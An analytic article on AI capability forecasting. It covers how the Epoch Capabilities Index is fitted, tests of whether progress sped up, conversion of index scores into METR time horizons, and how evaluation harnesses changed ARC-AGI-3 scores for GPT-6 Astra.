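C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the same sigmoid as before. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope α is large if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

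Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2. On the older one, a 2023 model scores 50% and a 2024 model scores 88%, a gap of about 2 on the logistic scale. Dividing that gap by the slope puts the 2024 model 1 unit ahead. On the newer benchmark, the 2024 model scores 12% and a 2025 model scores 50%, so the 2025 model is another unit ahead. The 2025 model is therefore 2 units more capable than the 2023 model, although nobody has tested those two on the same benchmark. Testing them on either one would reveal little, since the formula predicts 98% for the 2025 model on the older benchmark and 2% for the 2023 model on the newer one.

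In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs many models with results on several benchmarks. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 1 to every C and every D doesn't change any predicted score. The paper therefore sets the difficulty of an old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The ECI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper's units, these two models are at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit is about 24 ECI points.

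Among record-setting models, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or 13 ECI points. The formula doesn't use dates, so this steady rise comes from the scores.

### Two tests of the trend

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the record score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025. Both rates can be tested against the score of 167 that Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

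GPT-4 Turbo held the record in April 2024, at 127.3. Adding 8.3 points a year gives 147 by Astra's release, which is 20 points too low. That error is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Even 11 points a year, the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the early rate, gives 154.

The faster rate, 15.5 points a year, did much better. Gemini 3 Pro held the record in December 2025 with a score of 154.0, set on 18 November. Applying the faster rate from that score gives 166 by Astra's release, one point too low. The Rosetta paper's single rate of 13 points a year, applied from GPT-5 onwards, gives 164. A forecast of no change would have been 13 points too low.

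The test of the faster rate is close to a forward test, because it uses only data from before 2026. The test of the slower rate is a backtest with some leakage, because nobody had the index in April 2024 and Epoch AI chose that month as the dividing point after seeing the later data.

The one-point error also depends on the date. On 2 September, before Astra's release, the record was still the 162.5 set by Claude Fable 5 in June, and the same forecast would have been almost 4 points too high. Epoch AI allows for such gaps between releases by giving a range for the next record-setting model. Its trend line, fitted to data from 1 September, gives 165.3 for Astra's release date, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. The result was well inside that interval, though this forecast extended only three months past the last record.

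### Finding the change of slope

Epoch AI found the April 2024 change by fitting two connected straight lines to the 17 models that had set records since December 2021. It tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest sum of squared errors.

The bent line had a lower AIC than a single straight line (43.6 against 48.8), despite the penalty for extra parameters. It also had the lower AIC in 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets. The date of the bend is much less certain than its existence, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The AIC comparison probably favors the bent line slightly, because it counts the date as one parameter even though Epoch AI searched thousands of dates for the best fit.

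A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have seen the change. The table extends both rates from GPT-4 Turbo's score in April 2024.

| Record-setting model | Released | Score | At 8.3 points a year | At 15.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 128.9 | 130.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 133.0 | 137.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.3 | 147.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 140.7 | 152.2 |
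| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 147.3 | 164.4 |

In June 2024 the slower and faster lines were 1.4 points apart, a gap much smaller than the 90% interval for GPT-4o's score, which ran from 118 to 131. By December o1 scored nine points above the slower line, but a single high score could have been a one-off jump. The record would have reached 157 by September 2026 if progress had then returned to its old rate, or 169 if the faster rate had continued from o1. Forecasters needed scores from 2025 models to tell which was happening.

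AI capabilities may have both jumped and started improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures, using all the data up to successive cutoff dates, and compared the curves' errors over the six months after each cutoff. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index), separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

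A jump would also explain why the fitted bend comes five months before the first reasoning models. Two lines that have to meet can't show a jump, so the best fit bends upward before it.

Epoch AI can't give a precise growth rate, because several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the scores about as well. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. There was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. But the other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where companies can easily check answers during training, and progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

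The Rosetta paper also tested how quickly someone could detect a speed-up as it happened. In simulated data with moderate noise, its method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. But it also reported a speed-up in 38% of simulations that had none. Suppose one period in five contains a real speed-up and the method always detects it. In 100 periods, there would be 20 correct reports and about 30 false ones, so only about 40% of the reports would be correct.

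On the real data, the paper's method also put the bend in April 2024, with a rate 1.95 times as high afterwards. The alarm threshold was 2 times, so the method would not have flagged the largest change in the record.

### Converting capability into a time horizon

An ECI score of 167 doesn't tell anyone what a model can do. The Rosetta paper therefore relates capability to METR's time horizon. It fitted a straight line between C and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models with both measurements, and checked the line on the rest. The R² was 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithms. The horizon in minutes is:

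exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, C is 2.65, so the exponent is 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58 = 5.20 and the horizon is about 181 minutes. This is about a third higher than the 137 minutes Epoch AI lists for GPT-5 on METR's original tasks, which are the tasks the paper used to fit its formula. It is 15% lower than METR's figure of 214 minutes, but that figure comes from METR's 2026 tasks, so it isn't a like-for-like comparison.

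| Model | C | Converted horizon (minutes) | METR's result on the original tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 91 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 | 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 137 |

The two Claude models did much better on METR's tasks than the conversion predicts, probably because most of those tasks involve software and Claude models tend to be better at coding than their overall scores suggest. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after the paper, fits this pattern. Its ECI score of 155 corresponds to a C of about 2.86 and a predicted horizon of 6.5 hours. METR estimated about 12 hours, though with an interval wide enough to include 6.5.

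Small errors in capability become large errors in time. An extra 0.1 units, or 2.4 ECI points, lengthens the converted horizon by 45%.

The paper also gives two different doubling times for the horizon, about five months in the main text and about four months in a footnote. The footnote derives 7.6-fold growth a year from the product of 3.69 and the yearly gain of 0.55. The arithmetic supports the footnote, since a five-month doubling time would require a gain of only 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the paper's interval. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 500-fold at the four-month rate and about 150-fold at the five-month rate.

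Differences in units also make comparison harder. The paper forecasts a capability of about 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028. The formula gives 17 weeks if C is closer to 4.5 and a week has 168 hours. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so the same horizon would be about 17 months in METR's units.

### One number for many skills

The formula assumes that a more capable model should do better on every benchmark. The paper's results include exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its capability implied, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

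*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that this problem is growing. It measures the share of variation between models explained by a single general factor, the first principal component. On MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, that share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those from the following months, and 64% for those from September 2024 onwards. If the decline is real, a combined index will become a worse guide to how models do on individual benchmarks.

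The evidence for a decline is weak, because the 64% comes from only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even in random numbers. Scores on some of these benchmarks were also near the maximum by then, so the differences between models on them were mostly noise. And 64% is still more than the 40% to 60% that a general factor typically explains in human intelligence tests.

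The high figures also need caution, because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. Scores on almost any two benchmarks will therefore rise together over several years, even if the skills they measure are unrelated. So a strong general factor across many years of models doesn't show that general ability is a single thing. The Rosetta paper suggests that, for forecasting a particular skill, extrapolating scores on the relevant benchmark may work better than using the index.

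It's also unclear whether a one-point gain on the index means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The forum post *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The size of each step depends on the statistical model. A forecaster can still predict the index accurately, but "progress nearly doubled" is a claim about index points, not necessarily about capability itself.

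Points on different indices aren't interchangeable. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company, put Astra 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on its own combined index. Astra also leads by about 6 points on the ECI, but the match is a coincidence because the two scales have different units.

### Scores that change after publication

Each new result can change every score in the index, including those of models released years ago. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Four Models, Three Points Apart*, Epoch AI first gave GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 159, with a 90% interval of 155 to 161. By September, the score was 161.7. That 2.7-point increase equals about ten weeks of progress at the recent rate, although the model hadn't changed. A question about whether any model would pass 160 by the end of April 2026 could have resolved no based on the first score and yes based on the later one.

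The set of benchmarks changes too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly added benchmarks would count towards the index. Other organisations calculate their own versions. Globaia notes that METR's November assessment of Anthropic used Anthropic's version of the ECI and included newer, unreleased models. The growth rate in that assessment therefore can't be checked against Epoch AI's published scores.

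New benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale. If the best model scores 1% on a new test, its score on the logistic scale is −4.6. The test's difficulty is then 2.3 units above the model's capability if the slope is 2, but 1.15 units above it if the slope is 4. At 0.55 units a year, models would reach 50% in about four years with the lower slope and about two with the higher one. Scores near zero barely help to determine the slope. The Rosetta paper says its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make forecasts of when models will master them too late.

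### One model on two harnesses

Differences in how people ran the tests also affect an index. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks in its index itself with a consistent setup, but takes other scores from outside sources, which often use different harnesses for different models. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, show how large the effect can be.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

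| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different harnesses and different effort settings. At the same effort setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to over 80 at low effort, so no fixed correction can convert one harness's scores into the other's. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

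OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

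Even so, many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's official score of 7.8%. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage did this, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison, with both models using the Standard harness. This reduces the apparent gain from 92 points to 55.

### Checking whether two figures are comparable

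Someone who knows about the harness problem might instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 38.3%, since both models could keep their reasoning. Five checks show whether this comparison is valid.

| Check | Astra, 99.9% | Sol, 38.3% | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Semi-private games | Public games | No |
| Harness | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter | OpenAI's own setup with similar features | Roughly |
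| Elicitation | High effort | Maximum effort | Nearly |
| Date | Published on release | Published 20 days after release | Yes |
| Scoring | Number of actions, compared with people's | The same | Yes |

The difference in effort hardly matters, because Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort. Both figures use the same scoring, but neither is the share of games solved, because the score also depends on how many actions a player needs. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, although people can solve every game.

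The two scores aren't directly comparable because Sol and Astra played different versions of the test. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the official test, so its 38.3% is probably higher than it would have scored on the games Astra played. The true gain is therefore probably more than the apparent 62 points, but these results aren't enough to tell how much more.

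Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8% are more comparable because they come from the same harness and scoring method. If Sol's official run also used maximum effort, the difference is a 55-point gain between two models that OpenAI released eight weeks apart.
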